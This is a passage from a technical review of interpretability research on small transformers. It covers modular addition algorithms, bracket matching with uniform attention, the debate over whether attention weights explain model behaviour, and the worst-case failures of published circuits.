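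where $f$ is the neuron's frequency and $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ are its phases for the two numbers. They prove that if the two phases are equal in every neuron of a given frequency, these neurons together represent each pair as a point on a disc, exactly as the Pizza's midpoints do. Otherwise the points form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface on which $a$ and $b$ keep separate angles. The circle of summed angles that the Clock needs can't occur in either case.

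Their best evidence comes from two networks that Zhong and colleagues trained and published, one as an example of a Clock and the other of a Pizza. In both, two dimensions account for more than 99% of the variance in a group of neurons with the same frequency, and the points form a disc. If attention had already computed the summed angle in the Clock network, that network's points should have formed a circle.

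In newly trained networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded which pair $(a,b)$ activates each neuron most. With either kind of attention, these pairs lie mostly near the diagonal $a=b$, as expected if the phases are equal. The distributions of pairs for the two kinds of attention differ by only 0.02 to 0.03 on a statistical distance that is 0 for identical distributions. Both differ by 0.17 to 0.21 from the distribution for a network without attention that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together.

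The proof adds less than it may seem to, because it assumes that a neuron is a function of $a$ plus a function of $b$, which excludes multiplication from the start. The argument therefore depends on how well real neurons fit this form. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that with learned attention some neurons have an additional term that depends on the summed angle, which they interpret as attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. The 99% figure is also an average over all pairs, and a component with little variance can still affect the answer if later weights amplify it.

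Their own results on the older measures also fit poorly with the claim that the two kinds of network are very close. The distance between constant and learned attention is 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, which their table labels a very strong difference, and 0.208 for distance irrelevance. They correctly point out that the scores overlap and that neither measure always separates the two kinds of attention, but a large average difference remains.

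Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe all their networks, including those with a torus, as different ways to carry out one map from a torus to a circle. Any network that starts with both numbers on circles and ends with their sum on a circle carries out such a map, so agreement at this level is almost guaranteed, and the shared disc is the more informative finding.

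The logits don't establish which algorithm a network uses either. Yip and colleagues studied networks with constant attention, which should be Pizzas, and found that the Clock formula fits their logits better, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86 for the Pizza formula. This is because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to $-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$. This term raises the correct answer's logit when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite. If its coefficient were 0.3, for instance, the factor multiplying $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ would vary between 0.3 and 0.72, instead of between 0 and 1 as in the pure Pizza.

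Zhong and colleagues had noticed the circles with doubled frequency but judged them unimportant, because removing them lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%, or by about ten of the 3,481 pairs. When they isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, probably because doing so had removed the doubled frequency.

### What the attention weights can decide

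Suppose a head gives $a$ the weight $\tfrac12 + \delta$ and $b$ the weight $\tfrac12 - \delta$, where $\delta$ may depend on both numbers. (This ignores any weight on the equals sign.) If $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the vectors that the head copies from the two positions, its output is

$$\tfrac12(v_a + v_b) + \delta(a,b)\,(v_a - v_b)$$

A constant head produces only the first term, so any multiplication inside the attention layer has to come from the second. If $\delta$ is 0 on every input, as it is by construction with constant attention, the attention layer doesn't multiply. This doesn't determine what the MLP does with the sum, and the Pizza algorithm is only one possibility.

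If $\delta$ varies, multiplication is possible, but the network may not use it. The mean attention weight does not show whether $\delta$ varies if the head has no preference for either position. In that case, swapping the two numbers reverses the sign of $\delta$, so $\delta$ averages to 0 over all pairs. The mean weight on each number is then $\tfrac12$, whether $\delta$ is always 0 or varies between −0.4 and 0.4.

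The largest absolute value of $\delta$ would be more informative, and it is quick to compute for a few thousand pairs. If it is small, the second term is small on every input, provided that $v_a - v_b$ isn't very long. If it is large, one could fix the weights at $\tfrac12$ and count how many answers change. If few change, the network hardly needs the variation. If many change, the network does need it, but that wouldn't show that attention computes the summed angle, since the MLP may have adapted to varying weights during training.

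### Which internal states count as equal

Palumbo and colleagues applied their four axioms to the network that Nanda and colleagues had analysed, with learned linear maps to translate between vectors and the algorithm's values. After step 2, the algorithm's state consists of ten real numbers, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The network's values never match these exactly, so the researcher has to decide which states count as equal. The result depends almost entirely on this choice:

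| States after step 2 count as equal if | Upper limit on the equivalence error |
|---|---|
| they have the same effect on the rest of both the algorithm and the network | 0.000335 |
| all values agree after rounding to one decimal | 1 |

Under the permissive rule, the algorithm could have a cosine of 0.80 where the network has 0.55, and the states would still match if they led to the same answers. The test then mostly checks whether the final answer stays the same, which the replaceability axioms already check. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the equivalence axioms can show about internal behaviour. The error of 0.000335 is therefore good evidence that the network's state leads to the right answer, but weak evidence that it contains these ten numbers.

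The strict rule can fail over tiny differences, because 0.149 and 0.151 round to different values. If each of the ten numbers were off by 0.05 and the errors were independent, about half of the numbers would round differently, and all ten would agree on only about one input in a thousand. So an error rate of 1 shows that the values aren't accurate cosines and sines, but they could still be fairly close. The typical and largest differences for each number would be more useful than either error rate.

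The bound of 0.000335 is also looser than necessary. It is the Clopper-Pearson limit for no mismatches in about 8,940 inputs, or 70% of all pairs, and it allows about four failures among the 12,769. It assumes an unlimited supply of inputs. If the tested pairs are a random 70% of a finite set, the probability that three failing pairs were all left untested is only $0.3^3 \approx 0.027$, so the same data rule out three or more failures at 95% confidence. Running the remaining pairs would give the exact number, but it wouldn't settle which states should count as equal.

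### Bounding the MLP

When attention is constant, the attention layer needs no further explanation, and the remaining question is how the MLP doubles the angle. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the model on the inputs. Yip and colleagues explained how it works and bounded the error of their explanation without running the model on every input pair.

In their main network, which has 512 neurons and $p=59$, each neuron works mainly at one frequency. It has a phase $\phi$ on the input side and a phase of almost exactly $2\phi$ on the output side, and the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. The sum over the neurons of one frequency then approximates an integral:

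$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi)\big]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. Each neuron adds one rectangle to the area under the curve, as in the usual way of estimating an integral by hand.

The slope of the relevant curve is never more than 2, so within a rectangle the curve can differ from the rectangle's height by at most twice the horizontal distance from the point where the two meet. Adding up these errors, with an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly $2\phi$, gives a single bound that holds for all $a$, $b$ and $c$. The number of operations needed to compute it grows with the number of neurons rather than the number of pairs, in the spirit of the compact proofs for finding the maximum of a list.

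For the network's four main frequencies, the proved limits on the error are between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, more than ten times the actual errors of between 3% and 5%. The limits are still below 100%, the error from assuming the integral is always zero, so the explanation accounts for part of what the MLP computes. Yip and colleagues suggest that errors in neighbouring regions partly cancel, but they have no efficient way to calculate by how much.

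The bound also omits the linear part of the neurons' output, the $\tfrac12 x$ in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac12|x| + \tfrac12 x$, and covers only the absolute-value part. The linear part integrates to zero in the idealised calculation, but in the real network it makes the logits resemble the Clock's. Yip and colleagues leave a bound on the complete logits to future work, so they haven't proved that the network answers correctly. Running the network on all 3,481 pairs shows directly that it does.

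They repeated the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides, and they calculated error bounds only for those 100. The actual error was below 0.1 in 82% of the 358 combinations of network and frequency in this group. The integral therefore describes many networks with constant attention well, but about a third of the 151 were not tested this way.

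## Bracket languages: attention patterns that do not reveal the algorithm

In modular addition, knowing that attention is constant does not determine what the MLP does. Attention evidence can also be inconclusive in bracket matching, even though most people would know in advance which attention pattern to expect. Wen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a network can match brackets perfectly without that pattern. They call a method myopic if it inspects one part of a network, such as a head's attention pattern or a single weight matrix, in isolation.

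### The task and the expected pattern

A *Dyck language* consists of strings of correctly nested brackets. With round and square brackets, `[()()]` belongs to the language and `[(])` doesn't. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open. Wen and colleagues use a bounded version, with $k$ types of bracket and a maximum depth of $D$. The network is given the beginning of a string and predicts the next bracket. Any type of opening bracket can come next unless the depth is already $D$, so the harder part is predicting which closing bracket is allowed.

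The textbook solution uses a *stack*, a list that changes only at its end. It adds each opening bracket to the stack and removes the last entry whenever a bracket closes. The last entry determines which closing bracket can come next. After `[()()`, for example, the stack contains only `[`, so the only closing bracket that can come next is `]`.

A researcher who expects this algorithm would look for a head that attends mostly to the last unmatched opening bracket. There was some precedent for this, since Ebrahimi and colleagues reported in 2020 that attention maps from networks trained on Dyck languages were compatible with a stack-based procedure.

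### Solving the task with uniform attention

Suppose that the first layer has already labelled every bracket with its depth. In the second layer, each opening bracket contributes a vector specific to its type and depth, and its closing partner contributes the same vector with the opposite sign. For `[()()`, the contributions are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `[` | `(` | `)` | `(` | `)` |
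| Contribution | $v_{[,1}$ | $v_{(,2}$ | $-v_{(,2}$ | $v_{(,2}$ | $-v_{(,2}$ |

If the head gives every position the same weight, the two round pairs cancel and the head outputs $v_{[,1}/5$. Layer normalisation rescales this vector, which removes the factor of 1/5. The MLP then looks up the type stored for the current depth, 1, and predicts `]`.

For any prefix, the brackets left after the cancellation are exactly those still open, so the output contains the same information as the stack. The attention pattern contains none of this information, because it is the same for every string of this length.

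Uniform attention is also enough for the first layer. If opening brackets count as +1 and closing brackets as −1, their average is the depth divided by the number of visible tokens. A start token occurs exactly once, so the network can use it to compute that number and recover the depth. Wen and colleagues prove as a corollary that a two-layer Transformer with uniform attention, a start token and no positional embeddings can generate Dyck strings of any length. The networks they trained with uniform attention reached an accuracy above 99%.

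The head can even give most of its attention to irrelevant brackets and still produce the right answer. Suppose it gives every bracket at depth 2 a score of 4 and the `[` a score of 0. In `[()()`, the `[` then receives 0.5% of the attention and the two `()` pairs receive the other 99.5%. The pairs still cancel, so the answer is still `]`. A researcher who looked only at the attention weights would conclude that the head reads the wrong brackets.

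### The balance condition

How far can attention vary before the task becomes impossible? Wen and colleagues answer this for a two-layer Transformer with what they call a minimal first layer, whose output at each bracket depends only on the bracket's type and depth. Let $o$ and $c$ be the second layer's input vectors for an opening bracket and its closing partner, and let $q$ and $q'$ be those for two possible destinations, both closing brackets that leave at least one bracket open. With $M = W_K^\top W_Q$ for the second layer, the condition is

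$$(o - c)^\top M\, (q - q') = 0$$

In words, the difference between the scores of an opening bracket and its partner must be the same for every such destination.

The argument resembles the pumping lemma, a standard tool in the theory of formal languages that works by repeating part of a string. Inserting `()` into a prefix never changes which closing bracket is allowed next, and neither does inserting it a million times. If each pair left even a small remainder in the head's output, a million pairs would drown out the brackets that are still open. So an optimal network has to make each pair cancel exactly:

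$$e^{s(q,o)}\, v_o + e^{s(q,c)}\, v_c = 0$$

where $s(q,o)$ and $s(q,c)$ are the scores at destination $q$, and $v_o$ and $v_c$ are the vectors that the head copies from the two brackets. These vectors don't depend on the destination. The ratio of the two exponentials therefore can't depend on it either, which is the balance condition.

Two matched brackets don't need equal attention weights. If the closing bracket always gets twice the attention of its partner, the pair still cancels as long as the opening bracket's vector is twice as long. With two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4, there are 16 kinds of source bracket and 6 kinds of relevant destination, which gives 96 scores. The condition imposes 40 equations on them. If the embeddings allow any table of scores, 56 remain free, and a researcher could choose them at random.

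The condition is necessary when the value vectors are non-zero after the centring step of layer normalisation. For sufficiency, the theorem assumes that certain input vectors are linearly independent and that a fairly large six-layer MLP follows the attention. The condition constrains only the queries and keys, so sufficiency means that suitable value weights and a suitable MLP exist. According to an appendix, sufficiency fails for the standard GPT layer. This is probably because the surviving vector shrinks as the string grows, and the standard layer adds the residual stream before any rescaling.

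No trained network satisfies an equation exactly, so Wen and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If a network is close to optimal on strings of length $N$, the remainder from each pair is at most a constant divided by $N$, relative to the contribution of the brackets still open. The constant depends on how close to optimal the network is and how sharply its MLP can respond to small changes.

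The approximate version allows much more freedom on short strings. Suppose an open bracket contributes 1 and each pair leaves a remainder of 0.01 that favours the wrong answer. A string of 26 brackets contains at most 13 pairs, so the remainders total at most 0.13, which is probably harmless. But a string of 450 brackets can contain over 200 pairs, whose remainders total more than 2 and exceed the open bracket's contribution.

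### What trained networks learned

A network could solve the task with strange attention patterns, but training might never produce such a network. Wen and colleagues therefore trained two-layer Transformers with one head per layer on strings with two bracket types, a maximum depth of 4 and fewer than 28 brackets. Every network predicted the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time on strings like those in training.

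Most of the attention patterns did not look like a stack, and they varied with the random seed, the learning rate and the form of the embeddings. To measure this, Wen and colleagues trained each architecture from 40 random initialisations and compared the networks' attention on the string `[[[[]]]](((())))`. For each pair of networks, they added up the squared differences between corresponding weights:

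| Networks compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Standard, with positional embeddings | 2.20 |
| Standard, without positional embeddings | 2.27 |
| Minimal first layer, one separate embedding for each type and depth | 0.24 |
| Randomly generated attention patterns | 2.85 |

Wen and colleagues point out that the two standard architectures come close to the random baseline, but patterns can differ by more than this baseline. Random patterns spread their attention over many sources, so any two differ only modestly at each destination. If two heads each put all their weight on a single source at some destination, and those sources are different, the heads differ by 2 at that destination alone. An average of 2.20 could therefore mean that sharp patterns attend to different sources at about one destination in sixteen, or that diffuse patterns differ at every destination. The plotted patterns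 are better evidence than this number that the networks do not share one stack-like pattern.

The theorem describes networks that are correct on strings of any length, but the trained networks were well short of perfect accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. So the experiments mainly show that different *imperfect* solutions have different attention patterns. A defender of attention evidence could reply that these networks hadn't learned the stack, and that attention patterns would reveal it in a network that had. The networks with uniform attention are the best answer to this, since they do very well on the task even though their attention patterns can't be informative. But even 99% accuracy on short strings doesn't show that a network has learned a procedure that works at every length.

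Among networks with a minimal first layer, those that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse on the long strings. Wen and colleagues then penalised networks during training for changing a prediction when a balanced string was added in front of the input. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. The result agrees with the theory, but the penalty also trains the network directly to ignore matched pairs, which could improve accuracy by itself. In a test on prefixes, reported in an appendix, violation and accuracy did not correlate.

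### Why a single weight matrix is not enough

Another theorem in the same work concerns weight matrices and applies to Transformers in general. It considers a small target network and a much larger network with random weights and four times as many layers. The larger network's layers are also wider, by an amount that grows only logarithmically with the required precision. With high probability, *pruning* alone can make the larger network approximate the target. Pruning sets some weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

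This works because the subsets of a few random numbers have many different sums. Suppose the target needs a weight of 0.50 and the large network has random weights of 0.62, −0.35, 0.81, −0.27 and 0.14 along parallel routes. Keeping 0.62, −0.27 and 0.14 gives 0.49. Each additional weight doubles the number of subsets, so high precision doesn't require many weights.

In a corollary about interpretation, Wen and colleagues show that two pruned networks can approximate different targets even if they share an identical weight matrix. One target could match brackets and the other do something unrelated. A researcher who saw only the shared matrix could not tell which network it came from.

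The theorem assumes bounded weights in the target, bounded inputs and a fixed maximum length. More importantly, it shows only that such prunings exist, not that training finds them or that they are common among trained networks. It also concerns a single weight matrix rather than an attention pattern, which depends on the product of two matrices and on everything in earlier layers. The theorem is therefore a good argument against the claim that one matrix *must* reveal the algorithm, but weak evidence about how often a single matrix misleads researchers.

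### What a bound on one head still establishes

A proved attention bound still holds, whatever the rest of the network computes. If the softmax formula implies that, at a given destination position, a head gives the last open bracket a weight of at least 0.9 on every string in the declared domain, this rules out every algorithm that requires the head to attend mainly to something else at that position.

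But several algorithms can satisfy the same bound. One network might copy the type of the open bracket and use it to predict the next closing bracket. Another might copy only the bracket's depth and get the type from a different head. A third might have value vectors that are almost zero, so the head's output hardly matters. All three could have identical attention weights on every input.

The 2-SAT parser has the same ambiguity. A head can have a high minimum attention weight on the first literal of a clause whether it copies $\neg x_3$ correctly or copies the variable but loses the negation. Attention weights alone can't rule out the second possibility, but Palumbo and colleagues' equivalence test did.

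A low bound is just as ambiguous. In the earlier example, the decisive `[` gets 0.5% of the attention, but the network still gives the right answer.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had argued about a similar problem in text classifiers since 2019. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word before a single attention step. They kept the trained network fixed and searched for different attention weights that left its output almost unchanged. They found such weights for many inputs. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but substitute weights that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction. The original weights also correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance.

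Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no actual model had produced these substitute weights, and that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false. They trained complete alternative models instead. On film reviews, one of these had very different attention from the original model but a similar F1 score (a measure of classification performance), 0.905 against 0.902. They then used each model's weights to guide a simpler network that saw every word in isolation. The original weights gave 0.905 and the alternative only 0.700, which suggests that the original attention contained real information about the words. They still conceded that anyone looking for the one faithful interpretation should be cautious.

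In 2020, Pruthi and colleagues trained models to give little attention to designated words while still relying on them. The difficulty of such manipulation varies by task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's method did not produce different attention distributions on question answering and inference tasks. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) adds that one can't tell from a large distance between two attention distributions whether the second is deceptive or another valid explanation.

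*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review, concludes that attention is a partial but useful signal that researchers should test by intervening on the network. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested. It describes an intervention test that redistributes 16–24% of the attention in language models and checks whether their behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

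### What to add to attention evidence

For bracket matching, the value and output weights would be the most useful addition. With a minimal first layer, two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4, the second-layer head can copy only 16 different bracket vectors. A researcher can combine these with the 96 relevant scores to calculate the remainder that each matched pair leaves at each destination. If all the remainders are small enough, their total can be bounded for every string up to a certain length. This worst-case bound is on the cancellation itself, so it is much closer to the hypothesised algorithm than a minimum attention weight is. The MLP would need its own bound, because it must still process the uncancelled vectors correctly.

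Interventions can then test whether the rest of the network uses the result. Inserting matched pairs should not change the prediction, but changing the type of the open bracket should. An interchange intervention could also copy the head's output from `[()()` to `(()()`. If the network uses this output as hypothesised, the prediction should switch from `)` to `]`.

The effect of changing the attention weights is harder to interpret. Suppose a network gives closing brackets twice the weight of opening ones and compensates with opening vectors that are twice as long. If we force its attention to be uniform, each matched pair leaves +1, while an open bracket contributes +2. In `()()()[()`, the three round pairs at depth 1 contribute 3 in favour of `)`, and the open `[` contributes only 2 in favour of `]`. If the MLP picks the larger total, the network now wrongly predicts `)`. The experiment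 would show that this network needs its attention pattern, but not that the task does, since another network can use uniform attention throughout. Wiegreffe and Pinter avoided this confusion by training their baseline with uniform weights from the start.

Even with value weights and interventions, a researcher can't distinguish between algorithms that differ only in ways the experiments don't examine. A researcher can narrow the choice by stating which algorithms are under consideration. When Wen and colleagues imposed the minimal first layer with separate embeddings, the variation in attention fell from over 2 to 0.24, so attention can be much more consistent within a restricted family of networks. But the restriction must hold for the network under study. In a standard two-layer network, the first layer may pass on more than type and depth, and a researcher would have to measure or bound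 that extra information before assuming the network belongs to the restricted family.

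## Adversarial inputs: failures that a good average conceals

The earlier cases mostly showed where an average could hide a failure, as with lists like 40, 39, 39, 39. Other researchers have looked for actual failures, either by predicting them from a network's weights or by running many inputs and examining the worst.

### Repeated letters in small attention-only models

In a hobby study posted online, a researcher trained Transformers with four heads, no MLPs and 5,000 to 10,000 parameters on strings of 24 letters. Each string repeats a random block of six letters four times, as in `ABCDEFABCDEF...`, so after the first block each letter matches the one six places earlier. A network can predict these letters with an *induction head*, which looks for an earlier copy of the current letter and copies whatever followed it. This normally takes two layers, but one of the networks had a single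 layer with *smeared keys*, which make induction possible by mixing each position's key with the previous position's.

The trained networks also learned to suppress letters. Two of the one-layer model's heads attend to the last few letters and lower their logits, and the direct path from the current letter to the output lowers that letter's logit. The researcher detected this suppression from the eigenvalues of the matrix that maps each letter to its effect on the logits. The sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values is near 1 for a part that copies letters and near −1 for a part that suppresses them. This ratio was close to −1 for the direct path in every model.

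Suppression is a sensible shortcut on most strings. After the first block, the right answer is the oldest of the last six letters, so the more recent ones are usually wrong. But if the block is `AABBCC`, half of the predictions require repeating the current letter. The researcher worked out from the weights that such strings would cause trouble, then measured the loss:

| Average loss | One layer, smeared keys | Two layers |
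|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Blocks like `AABBCC` | 2.31 | 2.31 |

A procedure that copied the letter from six places back would do equally well on both kinds of string, so the extra loss comes from the networks' method. Switching off the suppression on these strings would test whether it causes the extra loss.

Only one random block in 17,576 has this doubled form, so these strings add less than 0.0001 to the average loss. A milder version of the problem should be much more common, since about 21% of random blocks contain at least one doubled letter when repeated end to end.

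The weights also suggested how the models would behave outside their training distribution. After `XYZRSTABCDEF`, the one-layer model should continue with the recent `ABCDEF`, and the two-layer model should go back to `XYZRST`. The two-layer model's loss was 0.73 on its predicted continuation and 6.42 on the other, which clearly supports the prediction. The one-layer model's losses were 0.73 and 0.99, which supports the prediction only weakly.

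### Three published circuits on their worst inputs

In language models, researchers often state their hypothesis as a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and connections that supposedly carries out a task. The usual test is whether the circuit reproduces the full model's output on average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked at the worst cases for three published circuits:

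- **Indirect object identification (IOI).** GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, reads a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" and continues with "Mary".
- **Greater-than.** The same model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" and continues with a number above 32.
- **Docstring.** A four-layer attention-only model reads a Python function with half-finished documentation and names the next parameter to describe.

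To run a circuit by itself, they used *resample ablation*. Each connection outside the circuit carries the value that it would have on a different input, the patch input. They then compared the full model's output distribution $M$ with the circuit's output distribution $C$ using the KL divergence, a sum over the vocabulary:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,C) = \sum_v M_v \log\frac{M_v}{C_v}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. When the model assigns one word a probability close to 1, the divergence is roughly minus the logarithm of the circuit's probability for that word, so a value of 7 means the circuit assigns it a probability of about one in 1,100.

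The choice of patch input mattered a lot. In the original datasets, an IOI patch input keeps the original sentence's place and object and changes only the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso sampled a million of these matched pairs. For their main results, however, they paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 patch inputs, so a sentence about a necklace could receive values from a sentence about a drink.

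| KL divergence | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs: mean | 0.59 | 0.08 | 1.38 |
| Matched pairs: 99th percentile | 2.49 | 0.33 | 4.57 |
| Matched pairs: worst | 8.83 | 0.60 | 9.97 |
| Mixed pairs: mean | 5.15 | 2.09 | 3.91 |
| Mixed pairs: 99th percentile | 9.25 | 4.23 | 8.03 |
| Mixed pairs: worst | 14.64 | 5.31 | 12.07 |

With matched pairs, the IOI circuit is close to the model on average but very far from it in some cases. In one sentence, Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The model continues with "Stephen", but the circuit continues with "Jacob", 6.5 logits ahead of its next choice. Here the circuit fails at the behaviour it is supposed to explain, which is avoiding the repeated name.

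Eight of the ten worst-matched IOI sentences involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, although these are only three of the eight objects in the dataset. The suggested explanation is that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but nobody has yet traced a mechanism.

The docstring circuit fails similarly. For a function with the parameters `options`, `result`, `context`, `user`, `tag` and `error`, where the documentation has just covered `context` and `user`, the model correctly predicts `tag`, but the circuit predicts `result`.

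The greater-than circuit holds up well. Its worst matched case is a sentence about sanctions that began in 1520, where the model's top choices are 30, 25 and 40 and the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. All six are valid answers, so the circuit still does the task, but it does not reproduce the model's preference for round numbers.

The results for mixed pairs look much worse and are harder to interpret. The argument for mixing is that the published explanation of the IOI circuit doesn't mention places or objects, so changing them outside the circuit should do no harm. But the circuits' discoverers never tested them this way, and the mean is already bad enough to reveal the problem without the worst case.

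Some of the published divergences also don't fit the listed logits. One of the ten worst mixed IOI pairs has a listed divergence of 13.50, yet the model and the circuit both rank "Allison" first. Judging by the logits, the divergence should be perhaps 1 or 2. The lists for the other two circuits contain similar mismatches. The divergences for the matched IOI examples do fit their logits, so those examples are safer evidence.

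### What a search for bad inputs establishes

The worst divergence in a sample is only a lower bound on the true worst case. The highest divergence in the published list of the ten worst matched IOI pairs is 7.07, but the summary statistics give a maximum of 8.83. The two figures probably come from different random samples, in which case even a million pairs are not enough to establish the maximum.

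High percentiles are much more stable, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove how many samples they require. Suppose that we want an upper limit on the $p$-th percentile, with $p$ written as a fraction. We draw $n$ independent samples, sort them, and take the one at rank $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$, where $\epsilon$ is a small safety margin. The probability that this value is at least the true percentile is

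$$F_{\mathrm{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n\rceil - 1;\ n,\ p\big)$$

where $F_{\mathrm{Binom}}$ is the cumulative binomial distribution. For the 99th percentile with a margin of half a percentage point, 1,049 samples give 95% confidence. (The million mixed pairs reuse the same thousand inputs and thousand patch inputs, so the cautious course is to count them as a thousand samples.) As with any random sample, this puts no ceiling on the worst case.

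The floor also depends on how hard one searches. The study of the three circuits only sampled at random, and a directed search can find far worse cases. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into about 10,000 simple active parts and predicted which of them matter at each position in a text. If the predictions are right, one should be able to remove the remaining parts, fully or partly, in any combination. An optimiser then searched for the most damaging combination:

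| Search steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the full model | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

If the search had stopped at 20 steps, the decomposition would have looked fairly robust. This search is over removals rather than inputs, but stopping a search over inputs too early can mislead in the same way. Even the 40.2 figure is only a lower bound.

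Third, the score depends on the ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the IOI circuit scores systematically lower with resample ablation, which fills in values from one other input, than with mean ablation, which fills in averages. Every such score describes the circuit together with whatever replaces the rest of the model. The lowest score found with one ablation is therefore not a lower bound for another, and mean ablation has no individual patch input to vary in search of a worst case.

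A lower bound on the worst-case error is enough to refute a hypothesis, as with the counterexample formulas for the 2-SAT neurons. Establishing an upper bound requires a proof, as with the certified sets of perturbations in more recent work.

### Later work on the same circuits

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether circuits reproduce the model's own mistakes. GPT-2 small makes only 225 errors on 26,000 IOI test prompts. Under mean ablation, the original hand-built circuit gives the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Because the model's errors are so rare, overall agreement would still be almost 99%, which would almost completely hide the circuit's failure to reproduce them.

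Some of this gap might be expected, because a model's wrong answers tend to have small margins, so a small disturbance can flip them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, and on IOI the gap remained for every circuit. The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the gap either. On a set of science questions where another model was wrong in 38% of the examples used to find the circuit, a small circuit still reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and 54.4% of the wrong ones.

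Restoring 63 combinations of an attention head and a token position to the IOI circuit raised the share of the model's errors that it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit therefore accounts well for the model's right answers but omits attention that often determines its errors.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, take a more relaxed view of outliers and describe them as largely benign. Their measure of unfaithfulness is a ratio:

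$$U = \left|1 - \frac{\text{circuit's effect}}{\text{model's effect}}\right|$$

If the model's effect on some input is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.03, $U$ is 2, which looks very bad even though the two differ by only 0.02. Extreme values of a ratio are therefore suspect, but small denominators don't explain the IOI failures described above. KL divergence doesn't divide by the model's effect, and in the necklace sentence the circuit confidently gives the wrong name.

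A single circuit may also be the wrong kind of hypothesis. Wu and colleagues find that differently worded templates for the same task activate different circuits. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for every IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, and these circuits divide cleanly into two groups according to the order of the names. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), Rai, Geva and Yao found circuits for variants of a task and tested each circuit on the other variants' prompts. Of 21 pairs of IOI variants across three models, only 3 transferred in both directions, 14 in one direction, and 4 in neither. They also showed that a circuit found on a mixture of two unrelated tasks can score well on both, so a good average doesn't show that there is only one mechanism.

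But circuits can also look different and do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for a copying task from common and rare tokens. The circuits had different connections, yet in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. The transfer test that Rai and colleagues used is therefore better evidence of separate mechanisms than a count of shared connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues also warn that many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even those the circuit leaves out, which can inflate the circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

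### Must an explanation hold everywhere?

How much these failures matter depends on what an explanation is for. Researchers argued about this in an online discussion of the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues had analysed. Elhage and colleagues described those models in terms of *skip-trigrams*, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together raise or lower the chance of some next token. They held that this put every parameter in an understandable form. A critic replied that attention can do more than this, and gave an example with four strings, equivalent to:

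`ACQT`, `ADQF`, `BCQF`, `BDQT`

The task is to predict the last letter. With skip-trigrams, each earlier letter adds a fixed amount to the score of T over F. Call these amounts $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and let $q$ be the contribution of Q. The four strings require

$$a+c+q>0,\quad b+d+q>0,\quad a+d+q<0,\quad b+c+q<0$$

No set of skip-trigrams can solve the task, because the first two sums add up to the same total as the last two, and that total would have to be both positive and negative.

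Two attention heads can together output T for A with C or B with D, and F for A with D or B with C. The first head attends almost entirely to B if it is present and writes nothing. If B is absent, the head attends to C or D, writing T for C and F for D. The second head does the same with A in place of B, but writes F for C and T for D. This works because B increases the softmax denominator in the first head, which reduces the attention on C, so the effect of C depends on whether B is present.

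The critic concluded that one can't understand an individual attention score between two tokens without knowing which other tokens tend to occur with them. A head might suggest related nouns in news articles, but attend to keywords and write nothing in computer code. Someone who read its weights one token pair at a time would expect it to suggest nouns in code too. The critic thinks interpretability for AI alignment should accept that a model's internals depend on its data and work with that.

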